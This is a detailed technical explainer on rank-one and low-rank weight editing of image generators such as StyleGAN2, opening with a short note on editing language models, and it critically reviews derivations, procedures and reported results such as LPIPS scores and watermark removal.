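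Earlier methods for inserting long passages into language models cut each passage into pieces and edited the key at the end of each piece. Liu and colleagues cut the passages at high-leverage keys instead. They made 500 edits in a row (354 on one smaller data set) and scored how closely the models' answers to reworded questions matched the wording of the target texts. When they added their rule for choosing cuts to EvoEdit, an existing method, the score rose in all six combinations of model and data set, by up to 13 points out of 100. Removing the rule from their own method lowered the score by 4.6 points on average.

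These gains are consistent with the formula but could have another cause, because changing where the text is split also changes which part of it each edit has to store. The scores also measure only how well the new passages are retained, not how much the edits disturb everything else.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The algebra is exact, so any gap between the formula and a real edit comes from the formula's assumptions. These include that the layer is linear and that $W_0$ is optimal. Real layers are not linear, so Bau and colleagues keep the direction $d$ but find $\Lambda$ by numerical search instead of by the formula. An editor can drop the optimality assumption by taking the layer's current outputs as $V$.

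To estimate $C$, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* explicitly assumes that the stored keys resemble a random sample of the layer's inputs, which Meng and colleagues draw from Wikipedia text. The formula protects each kind of key in proportion to how often, and how strongly, it appears in the sample. The assumption is fairly safe for an image generator, because random input codes produce the same keys that occur in use. But a language model used on computer code or Finnish may produce keys that are rare in English encyclopedia articles.

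The sample must also contain at least as many independent keys as there are channels, or $C$ has no inverse. A single image can in principle supply enough keys, but they all come from one scene. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest workable sample in three language models whose keys have thousands of numbers each. Researchers had usually collected about 44 million keys per layer, which took 36 hours on one graphics processor for GPT-J.

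With the minimum number of sampled keys, edits were less successful, and for Llama 2 the matrix sometimes had no inverse because the keys weren't independent. With twice the minimum for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and ten times the minimum for Llama 2 (still under 0.3% of the usual number), edits scored about as well as with the usual number on standard tests, which include whether neighbouring facts stay intact. These tests did not cover the models' general abilities.

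Finally, least squares limits the average disturbance but not the disturbance to any particular key. In the earlier edit with a mean squared change of $\lVert r\rVert^2/512$, at most one key in 128 can have its output move by more than half the intended amount, because each such move has a squared size of at least $\lVert r\rVert^2/4$. A 32×32 feature map has 1,024 locations, so this limit allows eight such moves in every picture, and all eight could be in the same window. The limit doesn't apply to inputs unlike anything in the sample. In the three-key memory, an edit meant to raise one output by 2 changes the output for the unfamiliar input $(3,-1)$ from 3 to 10.

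## From the formula to a working edit: nonlinear layers, context and rank

The formula for $\Lambda$ assumes that a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. A StyleGAN2 layer also scales the input channels by the picture's style, normalises the result, adds a bias (a fixed number for each output channel) and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The hat has to appear in the layer's output after all these steps, but the formula only controls the matrix product.

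Style scaling multiplies the weights for input channel $i$ by $s_i$, which has the same effect as multiplying entry $i$ of the key by $s_i$. If we take the scaled feature vector as the key, the stored weights act on it as an ordinary matrix. StyleGAN2 normally combines the scaling and the convolution for speed. The documentation for the 2020 code, copied on ecosyste.ms, describes a version of the generator that separates them so that the editing program can work on the convolution directly.

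The other steps are harder. The normalisation divides each output channel by the length of that channel's weights, so changing the weights also changes the divisor. Doubling $\Lambda$ then no longer doubles the change in the output, and no linear system gives the right $\Lambda$. Bau and colleagues therefore compute the direction $d = C^{-1}k_*$ as before and search for $\Lambda$ numerically:

$$\Lambda_1 = \arg\min_{\Lambda}\,\lVert v_* - f(k_*;\,W_0 + \Lambda d^T)\rVert,$$

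where $f(k;W)$ is everything the layer does to $k$, including the nonlinear steps.

Keeping $d$ makes sense because the nonlinear steps come after the matrix product. The weight change adds $\Lambda(d^Tk)$ to the product for an input $k$, so $d$ controls how much of $\Lambda$ each input receives. Whatever shift in the product the hat needs, a change along $d$ still produces it with the least disturbance to the product for other keys. A bias doesn't affect the difference between the outputs before and after the edit, and ReLU never increases it. Normalisation can disturb other outputs, because the edit can change the divisor and so rescale a channel's output everywhere, even for keys with $d^Tk = 0$. For a real layer, $d$ is therefore only approximately the best direction.

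In the layer with 512 input and 256 output channels, the search adjusts 2,304 numbers instead of 1.2 million. It does not penalize changes to other outputs, so only the restriction to $d$ protects them.

### Copy, paste and context

A user specifies an edit with three gestures on generated pictures. The first is copy, in which the user brushes over an object, such as a rider's hat. The program reduces the brushed area to the resolution of the chosen layer and collects the layer's output features there as the target values $V_*$. The second is paste, in which the user places the copy in another picture, and the layer's input features at that place become the keys $K_*$. Both symbols are capitalized because a hat covers several locations, each with its own key and value.

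The program pastes features rather than pixels. Each location on a 32×32 feature map corresponds to an 8×8-pixel block of a 256×256 image, so the brush can't separate details much finer than that.

A single pasted hat fits many rules, such as putting hats on this horse, on all horses, or on anything brown. The user narrows down the rule by marking similar places in a few other pictures, such as the heads of four more horses. The keys at these places, called the context selection, determine $d$. They need no targets, so the user doesn't have to show what a hat should look like on the other four horses. In his slides, Bau calls the tool for marking context the "Rule Selector" and the tool for copying and pasting the "Goal Selector".

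The product $d^Tk$ also shows where an edit will act. For six of their edits, Bau and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures and printed the twelve that scored highest in the context direction. These pictures show the edit's effect where it applies most strongly, so they are weak evidence of its effect on an average picture.

### The search, step by step

The full procedure for a rank-one edit is as follows:

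1. Generate sample pictures, collect the keys that enter the chosen layer, and compute $C$ (once per layer).
2. Take $V_*$ and $K_*$ from the copied and pasted regions.
3. Compute $d$ from the context selection.
4. Starting from the original weights $W_0$, adjust all the weights in the layer to reduce $\lVert V_* - f(K_*;W)\rVert$. Bau and colleagues use Adam with a learning rate of 0.05.
5. After every 10 steps, keep only the part of the weight change that lies along $d$, by replacing $W - W_0$ with $(W-W_0)\,dd^T/(d^Td)$.
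6. After 2,001 steps, do this one last time and put the new weights into the generator.

This is projected gradient descent, in which the optimiser takes free steps and a projection then returns the weights to the permitted set. In the three-key memory from the derivation, the weights start at $(1,0)$, and the aim is to return 3 for the key $(1,0)$. The second weight doesn't affect that output, so free steps change only the first and reach $(3,0)$. Projecting the change $(2,0)$ onto the direction $d$, which points along $(2,-1)$, gives $(1.6,-0.8)$, and the output falls to 2.6. If the free steps reach the target again in each round, the output after the next two projections is 2.92 and then 2.984, and the weights approach the exact solution, $(3,-1)$.

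The alternative is to optimise $\Lambda$ directly, which needs no projection because the weights always stay on the line. In the three-key memory, both methods give the same weights. In a generator they can give different weights, since a change along one direction usually can't reproduce the whole pasted patch. Unconstrained steps can fit part of the patch using weight changes that the next projection discards, whereas direct optimisation can change only $\Lambda$ and may change it more. This might explain why optimising $\Lambda$ directly caused larger unintended changes in all three of Bau and colleagues' comparisons, though they don't offer an explanation.

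One edit to StyleGAN2 took about eight seconds on a single NVIDIA Titan graphics processor, presumably with $C$ already computed. The example in the code's documentation computes $C$ from a sample of 1,000 pictures. With a 32×32 feature map, that gives about a million keys, or about 2,000 for each of the 512 channels.

The sample is biased toward typical pictures. Bau and colleagues run StyleGAN2 with truncation, a common technique that makes pictures more typical and less varied by moving each one's style code toward the average (here, halfway). The documentation's example uses the same setting when it estimates $C$, so someone who turns truncation off after an edit will generate keys that the sample hardly covers.

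### Using several directions

A rank-one edit adds the same patch of features at every location, varying only in strength, which may not be enough to produce a hat whose brim and crown fall at different locations.

To change $S$ keys separately, Bau and colleagues compute a direction $d_i = C^{-1}k_i$ for each, place the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $D_S$, and allow any weights of the form

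$$W = W_0 + \Lambda_S D_S^T.$$

$\Lambda_S$ has $S$ columns, one for each direction. The procedure is the same, except that the projection now keeps the part of the weight change that lies in the space spanned by the $S$ directions.

Using every marked key would give the edit too much freedom. If each of four horse heads covers 20 locations, the context selection contains 80 keys, and an edit that can use 80 directions out of 512 could fit the pasted hat in ways that also change fences and riders. So the program has to reduce the selection to a few directions, often just one.

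### Reducing the marked examples

Let $K_{\text{ctx}}$ be the matrix whose columns are the marked keys. The reduction has three steps. Whiten the keys with $Z = C^{-1/2}$ to get $K' = ZK_{\text{ctx}}$. Find the $S$ eigenvectors of $K'K'^T$ with the largest eigenvalues, and make them the columns of a matrix $Q_S$. Then convert them back to the original coordinates:

$$D_S = Z\,Q_S.$$

With one marked key $k$, the top eigenvector points along $Zk$. Multiplying this eigenvector by $Z$ gives a multiple of $C^{-1}k$, the direction from the derivation.

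Suppose the features have two channels, brightness and "ear", and $C$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1 because brightness varies much more. A user marks an ear in a bright picture, with key $(10,2)$, and an ear in a dark one, with key $(-10,2)$. Without whitening, the sum of $kk^T$ over the two keys has diagonal entries 200 and 8, so its top eigenvector is the brightness direction, even though the examples differ in brightness. Whitening turns the keys into $(1,2)$ and $(-1,2)$, so the diagonal entries become 2 and 8 and the top eigenvector is the "ear" direction.

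The order of operations matters. Santurkar and colleagues, restating the method for classifiers, describe taking the top eigenvector of the marked keys and then multiplying it by $C^{-1}$. As written, this procedure would choose brightness in this example, because $C^{-1}$ can shrink the brightness vector but can't turn it into the vector for an ear.

Bau and colleagues justify the reduction with an argument about compression. Imagine sending the marked keys to someone as messages, using a code designed for the layer's features in general. As in Morse code, common features get short messages and unusual ones get long messages. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $C$, the ideal message length for a key is

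$$-\log P(k) = \tfrac12\,k^TC^{-1}k + \text{constant} = \tfrac12\lVert Zk\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Apart from the constant, this is half the key's leverage. The average length over all the marked keys is the cross-entropy between the selection and the layer's features. (The formula in Bau and colleagues' appendix omits the minus sign, but the following lines have the correct sign and the result is unaffected.) The top eigenvectors account for most of this length, so dropping the rest loses as little as possible of what makes the marked places unusual.

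The features in a real layer aren't Gaussian, but the calculation can still be done because it uses only $C$. A more practical worry is that whitening amplifies unusual features even when they are irrelevant. If all four marked horses stood beside the same rare kind of fence, and the keys at their heads carried some trace of it, whitening would amplify that trace along with the features of the ears.

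A simpler variant ignores the correlations between channels. It replaces $C$ with its diagonal, whose entries are $\sigma_i^2$, and allows only directions that consist of a single channel. The best channels are then those with the highest score

$$\sum_{k} \frac{k_i^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

summed over the marked keys. In the example, brightness scores 2 and "ear" scores 8. Bau and colleagues used this score to find the units most closely associated with watermarks in their church generator, so that they could compare rewriting with switching those units off. A few marked regions were enough for this, without a network to label objects.

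One of the 2020 edits found its direction by optimisation instead of taking it from $C$. To reverse the reflections in kitchens, Bau and colleagues generated 15 scenes twice, with and without windows, and masked the areas of reflected light. They then optimised a layer's weights to make the output dark where there was a window and bright where there was none. Every 10 steps they replaced the weight change with the nearest rank-one matrix, found by singular value decomposition. The edit has rank one, but the argument that $C^{-1}k_*$ does the least damage to other keys doesn't apply to it.

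### Choosing the layer, the rank and the examples

The user chooses the layer, the number of directions and the example regions. By default, the program edits the 7th convolution with a single direction.

A layer that is too coarse or too fine has no key for the part the user wants to change, and the best layer also depends on the kind of change. *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN* (Wang, Bau and Zhu, 2022) describes a related method for changing shapes. A user warps up to ten generated pictures by dragging points on them, for instance to lengthen a cat's ears, and the program trains a low-rank change to one layer until the generator reproduces the warped pictures. In StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2, editing the 2nd convolution worked best for coarse shape changes, and editing the 9th worked best for individual parts.

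Bau and colleagues give no rule for choosing the rank. They used one direction to turn domes into trees, three to remove glasses from faces, and ten to turn domes into spires or remove trees in front of buildings. Too low a rank can leave an edit vague. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, changes of rank 1 and rank 5 failed to reshape a cat's ears sharply, but rank 50 succeeded. Their method learns its directions during training instead of computing them from $C$, so these numbers don't transfer directly to the 2020 method.

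An edit can overfit if its rank is too high. When Santurkar and colleagues removed the rank limit on edits to their classifiers, the edits corrected far fewer mistakes, even on the class of image that had supplied the examples. More varied training data can also prevent overfitting. Wang and colleagues generated unlimited variants of each warped picture by keeping the codes that control shape and drawing new ones for colour and texture. With these variants, training all the generator's weights reproduced the new shapes slightly better than a rank-50 change to one layer. The main remaining advantage of the rank-50 change was that it took up less storage.

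In Bau and colleagues' tests, directions taken from several pictures generalised better than directions taken from one. Wang and colleagues found that their method improved little beyond four warped pictures. But more examples can't help if the network's features don't capture the distinction the user wants. Wang and colleagues used ten examples to try to warp only the left ears of cats, and the edited generator failed to do it. When they hid the right half of every example during training, so that the right ears did not affect the training, both ears changed shape. They conclude that the generator is biased toward symmetrical cats. A user of the 2020 interface who marked only left ears might well get the same result, because $d$ can separate two places only if their keys differ.

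Fitting the target only where the user pasted it may also be a mistake. Santurkar and colleagues got better results in classifiers when they fitted the whole image, including the regions meant to stay the same. They suggest that this helps preserve the old associations, in which case it would partly make up for the missing penalty on other changes.

Some edits fail whatever the settings. The researchers told MIT News that certain rules appeared to be "edit-proof". Wang and colleagues tried the 2020 method on their warping tasks, and it didn't change the shapes. For cats, the mismatch between its outlines and the intended ones was 9.75 at rank 1 and 8.98 at rank 50, compared with 5.07 for their own method. For horses, the higher rank made the mismatch worse. They attributed the failure to the 2020 method's objective, which was designed for copying and pasting. Their own method is weaker at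 pasting. When they used it to add a star-shaped sticker to cats' foreheads, the stars appeared in the right place but were blurry.

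## What the edits did to image generators

Bau and colleagues measured the results of four of their edits. In a face generator, they replaced closed lips with open-mouth smiles. In a church generator, they replaced domes with pointed spires, replaced domes with trees, and removed watermarks. For their other edits, including putting hats on horses, they offer only pictures as evidence.

For each of the three replacements, Bau and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures and scored them with other trained networks. They used a classifier to count smiling faces. For the churches, they used a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it shows, to find the pixels that showed a dome before the edit and check what those pixels showed afterwards. To measure side effects, they masked the region that was supposed to change and compared the rest of the picture before and after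 the edit, using a distance called LPIPS.

### A distance fitted to human judgements

LPIPS stands for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. Despite the name, a higher score means less similar, and two identical pictures score 0. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced it because comparing pictures pixel by pixel matches human vision poorly. For example, blurring a photograph changes its pixel values only a little, but people notice it at once.

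To compare pictures $x$ and $x_0$, the program runs both through a trained image classifier (AlexNet, in the 2020 tests) and records the feature vectors at every position in several layers. It scales each vector to length one, giving $\hat y$, and computes

$$d(x,x_0) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p} \bigl\lVert a_l \odot (\hat y^{\,l}_{p} - \hat y^{\,l}_{0,p}) \bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $l$ runs over the layers, $p$ over the $N_l$ positions in a layer, and $a_l$ gives each channel a weight ($\odot$ multiplies entry by entry). Training leaves the classifier alone and fits only the channel weights.

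Zhang and colleagues collected the fitting data by showing people a small image patch with two distorted copies and asking which copy was closer to the original. They gathered about 484,000 choices, split between training and testing. On the test patches, one person's choice matched another's 73.9% of the time on average. A measure that always gave the more popular answer would score somewhat higher. Before any fitting, AlexNet's features matched people's choices 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for plain pixel distance and 50% for guessing. Fitting the channel weights improved the match slightly.

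LPIPS agreed less closely with human judgments in a recent test on whole pictures. In *CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026), 20 people used a text-to-image model to recreate target pictures, revising the prompt ten times per target, and then ranked their own ten attempts by closeness to the target. The correlation between LPIPS's ranking and theirs was 0.432, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. This doesn't discredit the 2020 scores, because comparing ten loose imitations of a picture is a different task from spotting damage to an otherwise unchanged one. But it is a reason to trust a gap between scores of 0.04 and 0.40 and to ignore one between 0.04 and 0.05.

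LPIPS also averages over positions in each picture, and the 2020 scores average again over thousands of pictures, so badly broken roofs in a few dozen churches would barely change the scores.

### Smiles, spires and trees

Bau and colleagues compared their edit with six alternatives. Two are variants of their method. One optimises $\Lambda$ directly instead of projecting the weights, and the other takes the update direction from one picture instead of several. Two others drop the restriction to particular directions, with one training all the weights of a single layer and the other training the whole generator.

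The last two leave the generator unchanged. They use Neural Best-Buddies, an algorithm that finds matching points in two pictures, to work out where the pasted object belongs in each new picture. A program then warps the object to fit and either copies it in directly or blends its edges into the surroundings.

In this table, the first column of each pair shows how often the edit succeeded, and the second shows the LPIPS distance outside the edited region, where lower is better:

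| Method | Faces smiling | LPIPS | Dome to spire | LPIPS | Dome to tree | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 method | 84.37% | 0.04 | 92.03% | 0.02 | 48.65% | 0.03 |
| Optimising $\Lambda$ directly | 87.44% | 0.14 | 80.03% | 0.10 | 59.43% | 0.13 |
| Direction from one picture | 82.12% | 0.05 | 90.14% | 0.04 | 39.72% | 0.03 |
| One layer, any direction | 90.94% | 0.30 | 80.69% | 0.29 | 41.32% | 0.45 |
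| All weights | 85.78% | 0.40 | 41.16% | 0.36 | 10.16% | 0.31 |
| Aligned copying | 94.81% | 0.32 | 69.99% | 0.08 | 46.44% | 0.09 |
| Aligned copying, blended | 93.51% | 0.32 | 69.63% | 0.08 | 31.18% | 0.09 |
| Unedited generator | 78.37% | | | | | |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, produced about as many smiles as the 2020 method, but with ten times the LPIPS distance elsewhere in the picture. It did badly on both church edits, converting fewer than half of the dome pixels to spires in one and a tenth of them to trees in the other.

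After the edit, 84.37% of the faces were smiling, but 78.37% had been smiling already. The edit added six percentage points, or about 28% of the faces that weren't smiling, assuming that none stopped. Every alternative except the one-picture variant added more, and Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less aggressive here. However, the edit was meant to open the mouth, and the classifier counts any smile, so successfully turning a closed-lip smile into an open one would not raise the count.

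The spire figure has the opposite problem. According to the appendix, Bau and colleagues counted dome pixels that the segmentation network now labelled as "building", so a flat roof or a stretch of wall would also count. The 92.03% figure is therefore good evidence that the domes went away, but only the pictures show what replaced them. The tree edit has a much more specific target label, and there the method changed a little under half of the pixels.

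Optimising $\Lambda$ directly converted more domes to trees and produced more smiles than the standard procedure did, but its side effects were three to five times larger. The table gives only one result for each procedure, so it doesn't show which is more efficient. Scaling up the standard edit until it also changed 59% of the dome pixels might have caused as much damage, or less.

The most useful comparison for the theory of the layer as a memory is with the method that trained the same layer without restricting the direction of the change. Restricting the direction cut the LPIPS distance by a factor of 7 to 15, and on the churches it also made the edit succeed more often. This strongly supports allowing only a few directions. It does not test the role of $C^{-1}$, because none of the alternatives used a direction computed without it, such as the plain key.

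The equations that Bau and colleagues cite for their two fine-tuning baselines move the examples toward their targets but omit the penalty for changing everything else. Their own search also omits this penalty, so the comparison fairly tests what the restricted direction contributes. But someone fine-tuning a generator in practice would presumably include the penalty, and the tables don't show how well that works.

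Bau and colleagues also asked people which edited pictures looked more realistic. For each alternative method, they made 500 pairs, each showing the same picture edited by that method and by their own, and two paid workers judged each pair. The researchers left out the tree edits because a tree growing out of a tower isn't meant to look realistic.

On faces, the fine-tuned and copied versions won only 6.8% to 9.8% of the votes. The unedited faces won 50.9%, so the smile edit did not noticeably reduce realism. The spire edit did reduce it, since the unedited churches won 63.8%.

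The one-picture variant's 47.3% of votes on faces and 48.8% on churches are ties, because with 1,000 votes chance alone can move a result by about three points either way, and by more if two workers looking at the same pair tend to agree. Optimising $\Lambda$ directly won only 43.0% on faces but 53.7% on churches, where its images may have looked slightly more realistic because it converted fewer domes.

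Each number in these tables comes from one saved set of user gestures. Nobody repeated the edits with a different pasted smile or different churches, so we don't know how much the results depend on these choices.

### Removing watermarks

The church generator sometimes drew watermarks, which it had learned from stock photographs. In 1,000 pictures, Bau and colleagues found 64 with visible text in the middle and 26 with text at the bottom. They tried to remove the watermarks by zeroing units, as in *GAN Dissection*, and by rewriting weights.

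Bau et al. marked the text in ten pictures and chose the 60 units most closely associated with it. Zeroing the top 30 units removed all of the text in the middle of the pictures but left six pictures with text at the bottom. Zeroing all 60 still left four such pictures and began to change the buildings.

The rewriting edit took its single direction from the same ten pictures. Its target was a picture from which zeroing 30 units had removed the watermark. After this edit, none of the 1,000 pictures had visible text in either place.

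Surprisingly, the rank-one edit did better than the example it was copying, in which 30 input channels were set to zero. Zeroing those channels has the same effect on the next layer as setting 30 columns of its weight matrix to zero, which is a change of rank up to 30 that a rank-one edit can only approximate. A plausible explanation is that the text corresponds to a combination of channels, none of which is used only for text. Zeroing a channel removes its contribution to everything, while a change along $d$ affects a location only to the extent that the whole combination is present there.

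The edit may not have removed watermarks completely, because finding none in 1,000 pictures is compatible with a true rate of up to about three per thousand. Bau and colleagues report that it changed the main content very little, but their evidence is a few pictures, and they didn't measure the edit's side effects.

### Reversing the light from windows

The kitchen edit reversed the effect of windows on reflections in distant parts of the picture. In the original Progressive GAN, adding a window to the wall made reflections appear on a shiny table. After a rank-one change to one layer, fitted to 15 pairs of scenes with and without windows, adding a window made the reflections fade, and removing it brought them back.

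Simple arithmetic shows why one direction is enough to reverse a rule of lighting. Suppose the key for a patch of tabletop contains a number $w$ that is 1 if the room has a window and −1 if it doesn't, and that the layer sets the brightness to $5 + 3w$. The table then has brightness 8 with a window and 2 without one. Adding $-6w$ swaps the two values, and this is a rank-one change because it depends on the key only through $w$. Getting information about the window to the other side of the room is harder, but the earlier layers already do that.

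Antonio Torralba, the senior author, told MIT News that associations learned from data could be "not only located but reversed". The kitchen pictures support this, but Bau and colleagues didn't count how often the reversal worked.

Bau et al. added windows to both the 15 training pairs and the published test pictures by forcing window-related units to be active. The edited layer might therefore respond to some trace of those forced units that ordinary windows don't leave. Comparing tables near windows that the generator draws by itself, before and after the edit, would be a simple check.

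### Edits with pictures as the only evidence

Some of the other edits were more flexible than copying and pasting. When Bau and colleagues lengthened one horse's tail, the generator gave other horses longer tails too, matched each tail's colour and shape to the horse, and kept the tail hidden where something stood in front of it. Removing one pair of earrings also removed earrings of different designs. After an edit that removed trees in front of churches, the generator could still draw trees beside them. The project page also shows children whose eyebrows have turned into bushy moustaches.

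Bau et al. also made three edits in sequence to one church generator. They removed the watermarks from its images, then added crowds in front of the buildings, and then replaced the tops of towers with treetops. The pictures show all three changes, but Bau et al. didn't measure whether each edit weakened the earlier ones.

Removing glasses worked only partly. Most of the frames disappeared and the generator filled in plausible eyes, but on some faces the arms of the glasses remained at the sides of the head, as did the distortion that a lens causes in the part of the face behind it. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that edits by location. The arms lie elsewhere on the face and have different keys from the lenses. The distorted cheek is a slightly misplaced piece of face, which an edit aimed at glasses would not necessarily correct.

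According to the project page, an edit leaves the rest of a model's behaviour "essentially unchanged". That is a fair description of the average result for the three edits with LPIPS scores, but the only evidence for the other edits is a selection of pictures. Bau and colleagues also published no list of failed edits, so we can't calculate a success rate.

### An outside test on bicycles

Rashad, Ahmed and Heyrani Nobari (2021), in *CreativeGAN*, applied the method to a generator of bicycle designs, aiming to make it produce unusual bicycles more often. They trained StyleGAN2 on 4,775 designs and generated 1,000 bicycles. They then automated the selections that a user makes in the 2020 interface. One program picked out the 20 most unusual bicycles and the part that made each unusual, and another marked the same part on five randomly chosen bicycles as the context. The edits had rank 15.

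New handlebars transferred with little or no change to the rest of the bicycle. New frames transferred too, even to bicycles with the saddle and handlebars in different positions, but the wheels often came out slightly distorted. One frame with very odd proportions led to broken frames and missing saddles.

Rashad and colleagues think the generator doesn't represent frames and wheels separately enough. The masks may also have contributed. The researchers had enlarged them to be sure of covering the whole part, and a frame touches both wheels, so some of the locations that determined the edit probably contained bits of wheel.

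One test of whether the edited generators were more inventive used features from an image classifier to measure how far 10,000 new bicycles were from their nearest neighbours in the training data. The distance increased in all seven edits. A second measure, based on image structure and only 100 bicycles per generator, increased in six. These increases could reflect damage rather than invention, because a bicycle with a warped wheel is also unlike anything in the training data.

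### Warping shapes

The generator could already draw the hats, trees and handlebars. Wang and colleagues wanted shapes it had never drawn, such as cats with rabbit ears or houses with curly roofs. Users of their method supply examples by warping generated pictures.

Wang and colleagues first tried two approaches that did not directly compare the original and warped pictures. They used the warped pictures as a small training set for a GAN, but ten pictures were too few. They also searched for a random code that would make the original generator produce a warped picture, but no such code existed. For a cat with hugely enlarged eyes, the closest result was a cat with somewhat bigger eyes.

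They therefore changed the weights. For each example $i$, with random code $z_i$ and the user's warp $T_i$, the edited generator should produce from $z_i$ what the original generator produced, but warped. The measure of error is LPIPS, used here as a training objective:

$$\arg\min_{\theta'} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{LPIPS}\bigl(G(z_i;\theta'),\; T_i(G(z_i;\theta))\bigr).$$

The loss covers the entire picture, so it also penalizes any change outside the warped region. This provides some of the protection against unwanted changes that the 2020 search relies on the choice of direction for.

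With only ten examples, this objective alone overfits. The edited generator reproduces the ten pictures but often produces blurry ears on new cats. Wang and colleagues addressed this with style mixing, which generates variants of each picture with new colours and textures. They kept the code $z_i$ for the early layers and repeatedly drew a new random code $z_t$ for the later layers. The cat's ears don't move, so the user's warp still fits, and each variant provides another training example without further work from the user.

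They also restricted the change to one layer and gave it a low rank, by writing the new weights as $W + UV$, where $V$ has $r$ rows and $U$ has $r$ columns. The full objective is then

$$\arg\min_{U,V} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{z_t}\Bigl[\mathrm{LPIPS}\bigl(G(z_i,z_t;W+UV),\; T_i(G(z_i,z_t;W))\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{z_t}$ is the average over the random late codes. The rows of $V$ play the part of the update directions $d$ in the 2020 method, except that training finds them. Wang and colleagues used $r = 50$. Training took 20 minutes for pictures 256 pixels wide and 40 minutes for 512, compared with about eight seconds for a 2020 edit.

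### Comparing the two methods on shapes

Wang and colleagues tested eight warps in StyleGAN3: four on cats, two on horses and two on houses. Each warp had ten training examples and five more for choosing settings and testing. The researchers scored the warped region, where the edited picture should match the user's warp, separately from the rest of the picture.

The 2020 method hardly changed the shapes. This table gives LPIPS distances from the user's version of the picture, so lower is better in every column:

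| Method | Cats, warped region | Cats, rest | Horses, warped region | Horses, rest | Houses, warped region | Houses, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 method, rank 1 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 2020 method, rank 50 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 2022 method, rank 50 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The 2022 method had an advantage on this measure because LPIPS was its training objective. The distance between outlines, which neither method was trained on, gives the same ranking as LPIPS for all three kinds of picture.

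The 2020 method left the rest of the picture largely unchanged, though this is easy for an edit that does very little. Four methods for training GANs on a few pictures changed the colours and textures to match the examples, so they scored between 0.53 and 0.67 on cats in the same test.

The strongest competing method was CATs, a network trained to find matching points between pictures. Wang and colleagues used it to transfer the users' warps directly to each new picture. On pictures of cats, it did better than their method, scoring 0.24 against 0.30 in the warped region, where lower is better. On horses and houses, which vary more in size and pose, it scored 0.41 and 0.47, worse than their 0.30 and 0.37. CATs also has to compare each new picture with all ten examples, while an edited generator needs no extra work after training.

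Wang and colleagues blame the 2020 method's copy-and-paste objective for its failure on shapes, but their appendix makes this less clear. There, they describe running the 2020 method with a reconstruction loss between the original and edited pictures, using the marked regions only to fix the direction. If that loss replaced the copy-and-paste objective, the objective can't be the whole explanation, and the fixed directions become a more likely cause. To lengthen an ear, the edit has to draw ear where there was background, so it must distinguish that patch of background from the rest. A direction computed from the marked region's average features may not be able to do that, whereas a trained direction might.

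The 2020 rewriting method may also have had less varied data. Wang and colleagues retested the GAN-training methods with style mixing, but they don't report doing the same for rewriting.

Besides producing lopsided cats and blurry stars, their own method changed only a few windows when they tried to turn the windows of houses into hourglasses. They suggest that windows vary too much in style and shape. Where the method did work, it was fairly insensitive to the exact warps used. They made a second set of warps by hand for every task and trained ten generators on random mixtures of the two sets. On cats, the average outline distance was 5.19, with a standard deviation of 0.30, close to the original 5.07.

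The same approach can change colours. The user paints over part of a picture and marks the areas that should not change. The loss compares the painted area with the chosen colour and the marked areas with the original. Cats given red eyes this way kept their dark pupils and glints of light.

### Adding edits together

Users can combine edits by adding up the weight changes. If $\theta$ is the original generator and $\theta'_1, \ldots, \theta'_K$ are edited versions, the combined generator is

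$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k(\theta'_k - \theta),$$

where $\alpha_k$ sets the strength of each edit. Wang and colleagues combined a change to the shape of cats' faces with a change to their eyes, and got cats with both. Turning the strengths up or down produced intermediate shapes, even though the original generator drew neither extreme.

If both edits are in the same layer, the matrix algebra partly explains why the combinations look good. The layer's product for a key $k$ becomes $Wk + \Delta_1 k + \Delta_2 k$, so each edit adds the same term it would add alone. But the nonlinear steps afterwards don't preserve sums, and if the edits are in different layers, the earlier one changes the keys that reach the later one. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that combined edits will look good, and the only evidence Wang and colleagues give that they do is pictures.

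Low-rank changes are convenient for this kind of sharing because they need little storage. A rank-50 change takes about 0.6 MB, compared with 4 MB for a whole layer and 60 MB for the whole generator.

### Does a general rule need a low-rank change?

Bau and colleagues restricted their edits to a few directions to prevent overfitting. Wang and colleagues' experiments provide a test of whether that is necessary. They trained all the weights, one layer, or one layer with a rank limit of 50, each with and without style mixing. The table shows the distance between the outlines in the edited pictures and the intended outlines, on examples that training had not used:

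| Weights changed | Style mixing | Cats | Horses | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 7.61 | 5.28 | 6.71 |
| One layer | No | 6.40 | 4.09 | 5.08 |
| One layer, rank 50 | No | 6.18 | 4.86 | 5.13 |
| All | Yes | 4.49 | 3.23 | 4.63 |
| One layer | Yes | 5.18 | 4.06 | 5.16 |
| One layer, rank 50 | Yes | 5.07 | 3.87 | 5.19 |

Without style mixing, training all the weights gave the worst shapes on all three kinds of picture, which agrees with the 2020 argument. With style mixing, it gave the best shapes on all three. It also changed the rest of the picture about as little as the rank-50 edits did, with LPIPS distances of 0.07, 0.06 and 0.11, against 0.08, 0.05 and 0.11 for the rank-50 edits.

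An edit can generalise without being low-rank if the examples are varied enough. Even without style mixing, most of the benefit came from editing a single layer. Adding the rank limit slightly improved the results for cats, worsened them for horses and hardly changed them for houses.

At first, this seems to conflict with the 2020 tables, in which the restricted direction greatly reduced side effects. The difference in training objectives probably explains it. In the 2020 search, only the restricted direction protects the other outputs, whereas in the 2022 method every training example also specifies which parts of the picture should stay the same.

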